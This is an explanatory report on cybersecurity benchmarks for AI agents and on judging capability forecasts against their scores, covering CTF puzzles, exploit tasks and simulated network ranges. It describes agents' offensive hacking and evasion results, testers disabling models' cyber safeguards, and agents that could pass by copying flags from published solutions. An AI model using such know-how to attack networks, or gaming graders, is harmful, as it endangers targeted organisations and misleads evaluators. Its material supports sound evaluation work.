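# Cybersecurity benchmarks for AI models and their use in judging forecasts of AI capability

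## What does it mean to judge a forecast against a cyber benchmark?

A cybersecurity benchmark is a fixed set of hacking or defence tasks that researchers give to AI models, with a rule for deciding whether a model has completed each one. The result is usually a single percentage. Forecasters predict these percentages, researchers test whether language models can guess them, and security experts use them as a starting point for estimating harm. Judging an estimate against a published score means treating the score as the ground truth, the observed value used to measure how good the estimate was.

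A language model on its own only produces text. To attack anything, it needs software that passes its commands to a computer, returns the output and keeps a record of the work so far. Engineers call this software a scaffold, and a model that works through it step by step an agent. A score measures the model and scaffold together, and the choice of scaffold can affect it a great deal. Yan's *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* describes a test on 40 simulated computer networks in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 captured critical assets in 3 networks with one scaffold and in 37 with another.

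Many of the tasks come from competitions in which human teams race to break into deliberately weak programs. In a capture-the-flag (CTF) task, the organisers hide a string of characters, the flag, where a player can read it only after exploiting a weakness. The grader only has to compare the submitted string with the real one. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) tested agents on Cybench, a benchmark of about 40 such tasks. Each agent had a command line and Python inside a sandbox (an isolated computer) and could make up to three submissions per task. Every task was run three times and the results were averaged.

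A benchmark score doesn't directly measure what most people want to know, which is something like the probability that a criminal with AI help breaks into a hospital's network. Nobody can observe that probability. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) point out in *Scalable Delphi*, a study of language models as risk estimators, that nobody can run controlled experiments on real adversaries, and that a single real attack reveals very little about the probability. If the attack on the hospital succeeds, the underlying probability could have been 20% or 80%. The probability also depends on what one assumes about the attacker's skill and the hospital's defences, so two experts who disagree may be estimating different things. A success rate on 40 fixed tasks is much easier to check, because anyone who has the tasks, the model and the scaffold can run the test again and count the successes.

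### Three uses of a score

The simplest use of a benchmark score is to settle a forecast. In a survey by the AI Digest, 421 people predicted how far AI would advance during 2025, and one question was about the best score on Cybench. The best score was 35% when the survey opened. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast was 62%, 20 points below the outcome of 82%. Someone still has to decide which published figure counts, a decision known as the resolution. For Cybench, the survey counted only runs in which the agent got no guidance about intermediate steps. Recorded outcomes can also change slightly, as when Epoch AI later raised the outcome for another benchmark in the survey, a test of ordinary computer use, from 66.3% to 72.6%.

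Researchers can also hide an existing score and ask an estimator to predict it. Lorenz and Fritz did this with the published Cybench scores of 20 agents. They removed one agent's score, showed a panel of language models the other 19 scores and descriptions of all the agents, and asked for the missing score. They then repeated this for each of the other agents. This method gives researchers 20 predictions that they can check immediately. But unlike someone forecasting next year's score, the estimator may have already seen the answer, so a good guess could come from memory.

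In the remaining use, the benchmark describes a level of capability, and the forecast is a probability about the world outside the benchmark. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) showed security experts a Cybench task and told them to assume that it was the hardest one a model could solve. The experts then estimated how likely a criminal group would be to create working malware with that model's help. They were given a starting figure of 25% for a group without AI, which was itself an estimate by professional forecasters.

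One group of experts thought that a model able to solve hard CTF tasks would greatly help criminals with limited technical skills. The other thought that isolated puzzles measure little of the messier work of building real malware. A later Cybench result could settle a disagreement about the score itself, but it would not show which of these groups had the better probability.

An accuracy figure for an estimator of cyber risk has to come from something related that people can observe, such as held-out benchmark scores, rather than from the risk itself. Lorenz and Fritz explicitly treat accuracy on such scores as necessary for a reliable estimator, but not as final proof that it is reliable. This seems right. If an estimator cannot predict a success rate on 40 puzzles, there is little reason to trust its estimate of the risk to hospitals, but it would take a further argument to show that an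 estimator that succeeds on the puzzles can be trusted on hospitals.

### Measuring the error

There are several ways to measure how far an estimate was from the observed answer, and the choice of measure can change which forecaster ranks higher. In an invented example, four agents attempt a benchmark of 40 tasks, and two forecasters, Ruth and Tom, have predicted the scores.

| Agent | Actual score | Ruth's prediction | Tom's prediction |
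|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| B | 30% | 40% | 10% |
| C | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| D | 90% | 80% | 70% |

Ruth is wrong by 10 points every time, twice too high and twice too low. Tom is always exactly 20 points too low.

**Mean absolute error** is the average size of the errors, ignoring their direction. It is the sum of |p − q| divided by n, where p is an agent's predicted score, q is its actual score and n is the number of agents. Ruth's is 10 points and Tom's is 20, which matches what most people would conclude from the table.

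**Pearson correlation**, written r, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the predicted and actual scores follow a straight line when plotted against each other. To compute it, one first subtracts the average from each list:

r = Σ(p − p̄)(q − q̄) / √[Σ(p − p̄)² × Σ(q − q̄)²]

where p̄ and q̄ are the two averages. The actual scores average 50, so their distances from the average are −20, −20, 0 and 40. Ruth's predictions also average 50, with distances of −30, −10, 10 and 30. The top of the fraction is 600 + 200 + 0 + 1,200 = 2,000, the bottom is √(2,000 × 2,400), or about 2,191, and r comes to 0.91. Tom's predictions average 30, and their distances from that average are −20, −20, 0 and 40, exactly the same as for the actual scores. His correlation is therefore a perfect 1.

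So Tom beats Ruth on correlation, although his typical miss is twice as large. Correlation subtracts the average from each set of scores, which removes any constant error. Halving every score would also leave r at 1. A high correlation is good evidence that a forecaster can tell strong agents from weak ones, which is enough for some purposes, but it doesn't show whether the forecast scores are close to the actual ones. A company that had planned to add safeguards once an agent reached 80% would have been reassured by Tom's forecast of 70% for agent D, which scored 90%.

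**Calibration error** is based on the idea that agents should complete about 70% of the tasks to which a forecaster gives a 70% chance. The usual version, expected calibration error, groups predictions into bins by size, finds the gap between the average prediction and the average outcome in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of tasks in its bin. With one bin below 50% and one above, Ruth's predictions and the matching scores both average 30 in the low bin and 70 in the high bin. Her calibration error is therefore zero, compared with 20 for Tom, even though every one of her predictions was wrong.

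With ten bins, the number Lorenz and Fritz use, each of Ruth's predictions falls in its own bin, so her errors no longer cancel and her calibration error rises from 0 to 10. With only a handful of agents, then, calibration error depends heavily on the choice of bins. Lorenz and Fritz also simulated a perfectly calibrated panel on two benchmarks with 40 tasks each and found that chance alone could produce a calibration error of roughly 4 or 5 points.

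The **Brier score**, made for yes-or-no questions, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better. The AI Digest survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' cybersecurity risk from low to medium. The median forecast was 60% and the answer was yes, so the forecast's Brier score was (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

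To apply it to a benchmark, one treats each task as a separate yes-or-no question and uses the predicted score as the probability for all of them. If the agent completes a share q of the tasks, the average over tasks is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The last term is the forecaster's squared error. The term before it depends only on the agent's actual score, so it remains even when the forecast is exactly right. In the example, Ruth's four values are 0.22, 0.22, 0.26 and 0.10, which average 0.20. Tom's average is 0.23, and a forecaster who predicted all four scores exactly would get 0.19. Tom's errors look small because most of his average doesn't depend on his forecasts. A forecaster could get below 0.19 only by predicting which tasks an agent would complete, so a Brier score for benchmark predictions is hard to interpret without that figure for comparison.

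### Score, skill and effect

All of these measures compare a forecast only with the score. That is enough to settle a forecast of the score, but a forecaster who correctly judges what models can do can still get the score wrong. Epoch AI found that many respondents in the 2025 survey expected AI companies to avoid publishing high Cybench results because such results might bring scrutiny. A respondent could have judged the models' hacking skill perfectly, lowered the forecast for this reason, and missed by 20 points.

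Skill, unlike a score, cannot be measured directly in the way a person's height can. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) calls this kind of theoretical quantity a construct. Evidence that a test tracks its construct is called construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 53% of the articles presented any such evidence.

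*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes two ways a test can fail to measure the skill it is meant to measure. It may leave out part of the skill, as when a set of CTF puzzles never requires an agent to avoid detection by defenders. Its score may also depend on something other than the skill. Yan notes that most cyber graders check only the outcome, so an agent that finds the flag in a published solution passes, as does one that breaks into the program. NIST, the US standards institute, therefore advises evaluators to read run records for signs of cheating.

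Even when a model earns every pass legitimately, its benchmark score also leaves statistical uncertainty about how it would do on similar tasks. NIST's *New Report* of February 2026 distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly on the benchmark without enough evidence to show that they differ on the wider population. A forecast of next year's Cybench score concerns only the benchmark's own tasks, but a claim that one model hacks better than another depends at least on the wider population, and with 40 tasks the uncertainty about that population can be large.

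Benchmarks measure real-world effects even less directly. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) breaks the expected damage from a type of attack into the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the harm when it does. A model's skill could raise any of these. But the damage also depends on who gets access to the model, what they want, and how well their targets defend themselves, and sandbox tests don't measure those things. The paper calls capability tests an "imperfect proxy" for risk. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science* (Keller, Steed and Bergman) lists, as one of the field's open questions, how well tests before a model's release predict its risks and impacts afterwards. A rise from 35% to 82% on Cybench could accompany a large increase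 in successful attacks or hardly any, depending on what attackers and defenders do with the same models.

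## Which benchmarks measure cyber skills, and what do they ask of a model?

A real break-in takes many steps, and in most benchmarks some of them are already done for the agent. The attacker first needs a vulnerability, a flaw that lets an outsider do things the program's makers never intended. The attacker must then trigger the flaw and build an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to take control of the machine. Only then can the attacker go after something valuable, such as a company's files. Yan sorts benchmark goals by roughly the same steps, and it matters a lot which steps a benchmark covers. A model could score 85% on a test that describes the flaw and requires only a crash, and still be unable to steal anything.

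The narrowest tests are multiple-choice questions, such as which kind of flaw lets an attacker slip commands into a database. They are easy to run because they need no scaffold or sandbox and a simple program can grade the answers. But a model can know the material and still be hopeless at a command line. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, began in 2023 by probing models through chat. As the models improved, it moved on to CTF tasks and then to simulated networks, as it recounts in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026).

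### Puzzles

Cybench takes its 40 tasks from four competitions: HackTheBox, SekaiCTF, Glacier and HKCert. The agent gets a short statement of the goal, some files and in many cases a server to attack, and it must return the flag. The fastest human teams took from 2 minutes to 25 hours per task. In the first tests, which Yan summarises, agents had 15 steps per task and kept only the last three in memory. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest score, 17.5%, and no agent completed a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. By the end of 2025 the best score had reached 82%, and leading models now score so close to the maximum that Cybench barely separates them.

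In an easier mode, the agent also answers a series of smaller questions on the way to the flag, such as which file contains the flaw. The best agent in the first tests got 46.8% of these right. A forecasting question therefore has to specify the mode, as the AI Digest survey's question did.

Even hard CTF tasks differ from real hacking. The player knows that someone has planted a way in, the programs are usually small, and nobody defends them. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has its own set of CTF tasks, which range from beginner to expert level. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025, but a year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time. AISI still cautioned that such tasks test skills in isolation, while a real attack links dozens of steps across many machines.

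### Known flaws in real software

CyberGym uses 1,507 vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects instead of puzzles. All of them come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that finds bugs by feeding programs malformed input. In the benchmark's main mode, the agent gets a description of the vulnerability and the program's entire code from before the fix, about 390,000 lines on average. It must produce a proof of concept, which is an input that triggers the flaw.

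Each program is built with a sanitizer, a tool that checks every use of memory and forces a crash when the program reads or writes where it shouldn't. The grader passes an input if it crashes the old version of the program but not the repaired one. The second condition is meant to exclude crashes unrelated to the described flaw.

Yan reports that the best result in the first tests was 22.0%, from GPT-5 with its reasoning mode on. By June 2026, GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI's version of GPT-5.5 for security work, had reached 85.6%, ahead of Claude Mythos 5 at 83.8%, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. OpenAI announced a newer security model in November, in *GPT‑6 Cyber*, so the record may now be higher.

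CyberGym leaves out the two hardest parts of hacking, so a score of 85.6% does not show near-mastery. The agent is given a description of the flaw to look for, and it only has to crash the program, which is much easier than taking control of the machine. An optional mode withholds the description, while others give extra help, up to the repaired code itself. The benchmark also covers only memory errors in C and C++ programs, because a sanitizer can detect those reliably. It therefore does not measure how well an agent can break into websites.

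### Building a working exploit

ExploitGym starts about where CyberGym stops. In each of its 898 tasks, the agent gets the program's code, a description of the vulnerability and an input that already causes a crash. It has to turn the crash into an exploit that runs commands the agent chooses, and use it to read a flag that it could not otherwise reach. The tasks cover ordinary programs (520), the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript (185) and the core of the Linux operating system (193). Two language models also read records of the runs to check that the agent had exploited the intended vulnerability.

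Results on ExploitGym depend on the time limit and the defences in place. Yan reports that Claude Mythos completed 157 tasks, or 17%, with two hours per task, and 204 with six. When the testers switched on defences that modern systems normally run, such as shuffling the memory layout each time a program starts, the count dropped to 45.

GPT-5.5 is another example. It completed 120 tasks, or 13%, in the benchmark makers' own tests, but OpenAI's figure was 25.95%, according to Neowin. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI used a more generous set-up. GPT-5.5-Cyber got 39.5%, and in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra, a later and more powerful OpenAI model, reached 42.4%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. That is much higher than 17%, but without knowing the time limits and defences used in each test, it is hard to tell how much of the rise comes from better models.

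ExploitBench is smaller and deeper, with 41 bugs in Chrome's JavaScript engine, each serious enough that Google offered $10,000 for the first working exploit. The agent receives a short description of the bug and the patch that fixed it, but no input that triggers a crash. Real attackers are often in a similar position, because a published patch shows them where the flaw was and many people are slow to install it.

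The grader awards credit at five stages: reaching the faulty lines, crashing the program, gaining limited control of memory, escaping the barrier that Chrome puts around the engine, and running the agent's own instructions. In the first tests, most publicly available models could cause the crash, but none escaped the barrier. Yan reports that Claude Mythos Preview, which was not publicly available, reached the last stage for 18 of the 41 bugs.

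GPT-6 Astra has since scored 100% on ExploitBench. OpenAI also tested it on a version rebuilt from vulnerabilities of the previous three months, and noze reports that it scored 39.0% on that one. The newer bugs may be harder, or the older ones, or exploits for them, may have been in the model's training data. Someone who had forecast "the ExploitBench score" would want to know which version counted.

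#### Websites and money

In CVE-Bench, agents attack running copies of real web applications, using 40 vulnerabilities that the US government's public catalogue rates as critical. A website can be attacked in many ways, so the grader checks only the result and accepts any of eight outcomes, including knocking the site offline, copying secret data and logging in as an administrator. The best agent in the first published results, from 2025, exploited 10% of the applications without a description of the flaw and about 13% with one. That agent ran on GPT-4o, so these numbers are of little use for judging a model from late 2026.

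A newer web benchmark, BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?*, also withholds the source code, so the agent sees only what an outside visitor would see. It has 100 private exercises with four stages each, and an agent gets credit for an exercise only if it proves all four. On 25 November 2026, Claude Opus 5 led with 22 exercises. It had proved 178 of the 400 stages, so it often proved some of an exercise's stages but not all of them.

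BB Arena's makers also sell exercises for training AI models, which gives them an interest in a test that models still fail. They left 11 of 31 configurations out of the ranking because the models refused too many tasks, and GPT-6 Astra is not among the 20 that remain. A low top score therefore doesn't establish that the strongest models find these exercises hard. GPT-6 Sol solved 5 exercises, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 12. The newer model used just over a third as much text, which suggests that it gave up sooner rather than knew less.

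SCONE-bench tests whether an agent can steal cryptocurrency from smart contracts, the programs that hold and move it. Its 405 tasks use contracts that thieves robbed between 2020 and 2025. The agent works on a private copy of the blockchain as it stood just before the original theft, and passes if it gains at least 0.1 of a coin. Yan reports that ten models together exploited 207 of the contracts, taking a simulated $550 million. Because accounts of these thefts are online, a separate test used 20 contracts that thieves robbed only after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5 exploited 13 of them, so memory can't explain all of its success.

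### Finding flaws and fixing them

So far the agent has mostly been an attacker, and usually one with a good hint. BountyBench, a 2025 benchmark led by researchers at Stanford University, removes the hint in some tasks and adds defence in others. It uses 40 bug bounties, cases in which an organisation paid an outsider for reporting a vulnerability, from 25 real systems. It scores three skills separately:

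- **Detection:** the agent gets the system without any description of a flaw, and must find one and prove it with an exploit.
- **Exploitation:** the agent gets a description of a particular flaw and must write an exploit for it.
- **Patching:** the agent gets the description and must change the code so that the known exploit fails and the system still works.

The early results are now out of date, but they showed a large gap between the skills. OpenAI's Codex CLI, a coding agent running the company's o3 model, patched 90% of the vulnerabilities, exploited 47.5% and detected 12.5%. A single "cyber score" would have hidden this gap. The agent would have been much more useful for fixing flaws a company already knew about than for finding unknown ones.

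The three tasks gave the agent different information, so its scores alone don't show that AI favoured defenders in 2025. The agent had a description of the flaw when it patched but not when it detected, which explains part of the gap. Patching also resembles ordinary programming, which companies had trained coding agents to do. And defenders need detection as much as attackers do, since they can't fix a flaw they haven't noticed. Comparing patching with exploitation is fairer, because the agent had a description for both, and this agent was better at patching.

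CVE-Bench also provides evidence that searching is difficult. Yan reports that insufficient exploration caused 67.5% to 80% of failures when agents had no description, and 37.5% to 55% when they had one. Companies have since worked on this weakness. OpenAI, for example, presents GPT-6 Cyber as a model for finding exploitable vulnerabilities as well as fixing them, so the 2025 gap should not be used to predict how current models perform.

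### Attacking a whole network

A cyber range is a simulated network used to test whether an agent can sustain an attack over many steps. In most companies, an attacker who breaks into one program must still collect passwords and move from computer to computer to reach the valuable data.

MHBench includes the 40 simulated networks on which a change of scaffold raised Claude Sonnet 4's successes from 3 to 37. Each network has between 22 and 50 machines, and ten of the networks imitate real incidents, such as the 2017 theft of data from the credit agency Equifax. The better scaffold lets the model give broad orders, for example to scan the network or move to another machine, and other agents work out the commands. When the researchers removed the broad orders, the success rate fell to zero, according to Yan. MHBench counts a network as a success if the agent captures just one critical asset,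 which is much easier than taking over the whole network.

#### The Last Ones

The Last Ones, the first corporate range from the AI Security Institute (AISI), is a chain of 32 steps that runs from exploring a network to taking full control of it. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across the ten attempts, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached that limit.

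In May a newer version of the same model finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts, according to an AISI post quoted in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). The rise from 3 to 6 is weak evidence of improvement, because if the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still come out at least that far ahead nearly one time in five by chance. But the newer version was also the first model to finish AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an organisation that runs industrial equipment. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts. The April version had got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so its ability to attack the equipment went untested.

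The Last Ones was an easy target because it had no active defenders, few defensive tools, and no penalty for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once given access, but that the test could not show how it would do against well-defended ones.

The security company Irregular went further towards realism with *CyScenarioBench*. The company studies real incidents, maps the choices the attackers faced and builds new networks around similar choices. Some scenarios include simulated employees who may fall for a deceptive message, recordings of meetings in which someone mentions a password, and monitoring tools that react to the intruder.

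CyScenarioBench has three levels: a single task, one sequence of steps, and a full campaign with several possible routes. Irregular records where an agent goes wrong, for instance by pursuing a dead end or losing track of what it has already changed. It keeps the scenarios private so that models can't learn them in training. Outsiders therefore can't run the test, which makes its results harder to check than Cybench's. Irregular also acknowledges that no simulation fully reproduces real defenders, and that its measures of how errors build up over a long attack are still coarse.

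### Zero Energy

AISI then spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, a range that it expected to last. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no weak route put there on purpose, so an agent would have to find a way in that the designers didn't know about. The security firm SpecterOps helped build the range, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI's technical report, gives the aim as testing whether models can discover and exploit a route through such a network on their own.

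The network has three separate parts for office work, management and research. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), the network's defences include single sign-on, a dedicated computer for administrators' work, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and endpoint protection, which is software that watches individual computers for malicious activity. The agent started on a machine connected to the network but had no login for the network. Its goal was to gain control of the Windows systems in the research part, and it had to obtain the scrambled form of the main administrator's password as proof. It received no instructions beyond that goal.

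AISI published the outcome on 1 December 2026:

| Model | Completed runs that solved the range | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

A technical fault unrelated to the model cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs, but it may sometimes fail. A model that succeeded only 78% of the time would complete all twelve in about one of every twenty sets of twelve runs. But luck can't plausibly explain the gap between the two Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released only in July. AISI noted that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

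Several headlines used the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, also gives the medians, which are about three times higher. Some coverage compared the five hours with the five months AISI needed to build the range. Thesis9 points out that this compares the time to make a test with the time to pass it. AISI has no precise figure for how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones.

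AISI was most impressed by how the models got in. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. It is consistent with there being no planted route, since an agent that could only repeat known techniques would have had much less to work with.

#### What Zero Energy left out

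The AI Security Institute (AISI) disabled the models' cyber safeguards, the training and filters that make them refuse to help with hacking, so its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that the results don't reflect the models in public use. The difference could be large, since OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own tests of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help. Zero Energy measures what the models can do with safeguards off, which is the right measure if the worry is that someone will steal a model or remove them. It overestimates what a criminal with an ordinary account could do.

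A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. They still had no passwords, but in effect they started partly inside the network. This weakens the result as evidence about breaking in from the internet. The error matters less for the rest of the attack, and AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

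Other caveats concern the network. Zorz reports that AISI had turned off a Windows feature that helps protect stored passwords, because it worked badly in the simulation, and that the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or neglected old systems. A real company's network could be harder to attack because there is more to search through, or easier because it has more forgotten weak spots. Thesis9 adds that the agents had no internet access, and that AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling" because better scaffolds or larger budgets might improve it.

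The most important omission was a security team, human or AI, to watch for intruders and respond to them. Endpoint protection ran automatically, but the models could spend 15 or 40 hours on experiments without anyone removing them. A real attacker may not have that long, so the result is weak evidence of whether the models could stay hidden.

Irregular has tested evasion, the skill of avoiding detection, separately in FrontierCyber, a benchmark with both short challenges and longer scenarios. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model averaged 100% on the short challenges in network attack, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85%. On evasion, which Zero Energy hardly required, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%.

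Irregular also reports that GPT-6 Astra did not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". This seems to contradict AISI's result with the same model, but "hardened" has no standard meaning. AISI's network followed many standard defensive practices, yet it had one protection switched off, a faulty router and nobody monitoring it. A forecast that AI would "defeat a hardened network by the end of 2026" could be true by AISI's test and false by Irregular's.

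### The scores side by side

The table gives a high score for each benchmark with a single main result, and for two of BountyBench's three skills. The scores' dates differ by more than a year, so a low score may only mean that nobody has published a recent one.

| Benchmark | Skill | Tasks | How the grader decides | High score and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Solving CTF puzzles | 40 | Compares the flag | 82%, end of 2025 |
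| CyberGym | Triggering a described flaw | 1,507 | Old version crashes, repaired one doesn't | 85.6%, June 2026 |
| ExploitGym | Turning a crash into control | 898 | Flag, plus a check of run records | 42.4%, September 2026 |
| ExploitBench | Exploiting browser bugs from their patches | 41 | Five stages of control | 100%, September 2026 (39.0% on newer bugs) |
| CVE-Bench | Attacking web applications | 40 | Any of eight kinds of damage | 13%, 2025 |
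| BB Arena | Attacking websites without source code | 100 | Proof of four stages | 22%, November 2026 |
| SCONE-bench | Stealing from smart contracts | 405 | Balance of coins | 51%, ten models combined, 2025 |
| BountyBench | Detecting and patching flaws | 40 bounties | Exploits and system tests | 12.5% detecting, 90% patching, 2025 |
| MHBench | Capturing assets in networks | 40 networks | At least one asset captured | 37 of 40 networks, 2025 |
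| The Last Ones | Taking over a weak network | 1 range, 32 steps | Steps completed | 6 of 10 runs, May 2026 |
| Cooling Tower | Attacking an industrial network | 1 range | Range completed | 3 of 10 runs, May 2026 |
| Zero Energy | Finding a way through a defended network | 1 range | Administrator's password data recovered | 12 of 12 runs, November 2026 |

GPT-6 Astra's results don't fall as the tasks get broader. It solved Zero Energy, which involves attacking a whole network, in every completed run, but it solved only 42.4% of ExploitGym, where each task targets a single program. One reason is that an agent attacking a network can choose a route that avoids programs it can't break, whereas in ExploitGym it must exploit a particular flaw, which may be very hard or even impossible to exploit with the defences switched on.

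The percentages also measure different things. CyberGym's 85.6% covers 1,507 different vulnerabilities, so we can reasonably expect a similar success rate on other flaws of the same kind. Zero Energy's perfect score comes from 12 attempts at one network. It shows that GPT-6.2 Astra can reliably defeat that network, but another network built to the same standard by a different team might have stopped it every time.

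## How is a benchmark score produced?

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 17.5% in the first Cybench tests, which means that it solved 7 of the 40 tasks. To produce that score, the testers had to decide what the agent would see, how long it could work, how many answers it could give and what would count as a solution. Other reasonable decisions would have changed the score, sometimes by a lot.

### One task from start to finish

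*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) uses a task called MOTP as its example. The target is a website whose login page asks for a username, a password and three one-time codes. The competition's organisers left the username and password in the site's files and planted a bug that lets a visitor bypass the codes.

The testers start two sandboxed computers. The agent uses one, which has common hacking tools and a copy of the website's files with a dummy string in place of the flag. The other runs the live website and holds the real flag. The agent can reach the website only over the network, as any visitor would.

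The scaffold then sends the model instructions that include a list of the files, the website's address and a request for the flag. The model replies with notes (a reflection on the last result, a plan, a log of what it has tried) and one command. The scaffold runs the command, sends back the output and requests another command. The scaffold keeps only the last three exchanges, so the model loses anything older unless it has copied it into its notes.

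The agent could give only one answer per run, and the run ended when it did or after 15 steps. A small program compared the answer with the real flag and recorded 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. It also recorded 1 if the flag turned up in the output of a command, even if the agent never submitted it. The published score is the average of the 40 ones and zeros.

All eight models in the first tests scored 0 on MOTP when they worked unguided, with only the instructions and the files. The easier guided mode splits the task into smaller questions that lead to the flag, and the agent gets five steps and can submit one answer for each. GPT-4o answered four of MOTP's five questions correctly, including the last, which asks for the flag itself. It therefore scored 0 without guidance, 1 for finding the flag with guidance, and 0.8 for its share of correct answers. Zhang and colleagues publish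 an average for each of these three measures, so "the Cybench score" could refer to any of them.

With guidance, GPT-4o went from 5 flags to 7, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 7 to 6. Each model had a single attempt per task, so changes this small may be luck.

CyberGym's grader checks whether an input crashes the old version of a program but not the repaired one, instead of checking a flag. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lets the agent submit an input, see what the old version did with it, and try again, for up to 100 steps. This is much more lenient than allowing one answer in 15 steps. Unlike a flag check, however, the crash test also depends on the repair. In the first tests, the grader failed 759 inputs because they crashed the repaired version too, although a few had exposed real vulnerabilities that nobody knew about.

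### One attempt or several?

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so an agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Testers who run each task several times can report either the average success rate or pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass@k is often much higher than the average.

If an agent has a 20% chance of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Its pass@10, the chance that at least one of the ten attempts succeeds, is therefore about 89%.

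A benchmark average is not enough to calculate how much an agent's score would rise with more attempts. An agent that averages 20% on 40 tasks might have a 20% chance of solving each task, in which case ten attempts at each would raise the share solved at least once to about 89%. Or it might always solve the same 8 tasks and never the other 32, in which case the share would still be 20% after a thousand attempts.

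The early Cybench results look more like the second agent's. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the tasks in one attempt. If it had had a 12.5% chance on every task, it would have solved about 33% when given three attempts, but it solved 17.5%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 17.5% with one attempt and with three, while the same calculation gives 44% for three.

In practice nobody knows the true chance for each task, so testers have to estimate pass@k from a limited number of runs. The standard method comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They run each task n times, where n is at least k, count the successes c, and compute

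pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n. The fraction is the share of those picks that contain only failures. Averaging the result over all tasks gives the benchmark's pass@k.

The simpler method of substituting the measured success rate c/n for p in 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ gives an estimate that is too low on average. Suppose a task has a true success rate of 50%, so that pass@2 is 75%, and the testers run it twice. They have a 25% chance of seeing no successes, a 50% chance of seeing one and a 25% chance of seeing two. The simple method gives 0%, 75% and 100% in these cases, which averages 62.5%. The standard estimator gives 0%, 100% and 100%, which averages 75%, the true value.

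Pass@k is more relevant for an attacker who can easily try again and can see when an attempt has worked. The average success rate is more relevant for an attacker who will get caught after one failure. Pass@k also doesn't account for the cost of the attempts. Irregular has therefore proposed reporting the cost per success, which is the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. At $10 a run and a 20% success rate, each success costs $50.

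### How hard is a task?

Cybench rates a puzzle's difficulty by its first solve time, which is how long the fastest human team took to solve it in the original competition. These times range from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. They are based on human performance, unlike the points that organisers assign to a puzzle beforehand.

It also predicted the first results well. No unguided agent solved a task above the 11-minute mark, and at least one model solved 8 of the 11 tasks at or below it. Among those 11 tasks, though, it ranked difficulty poorly. All eight models solved Dynastic, which had taken the fastest team 9 minutes, but none solved Urgent, which had taken 4.

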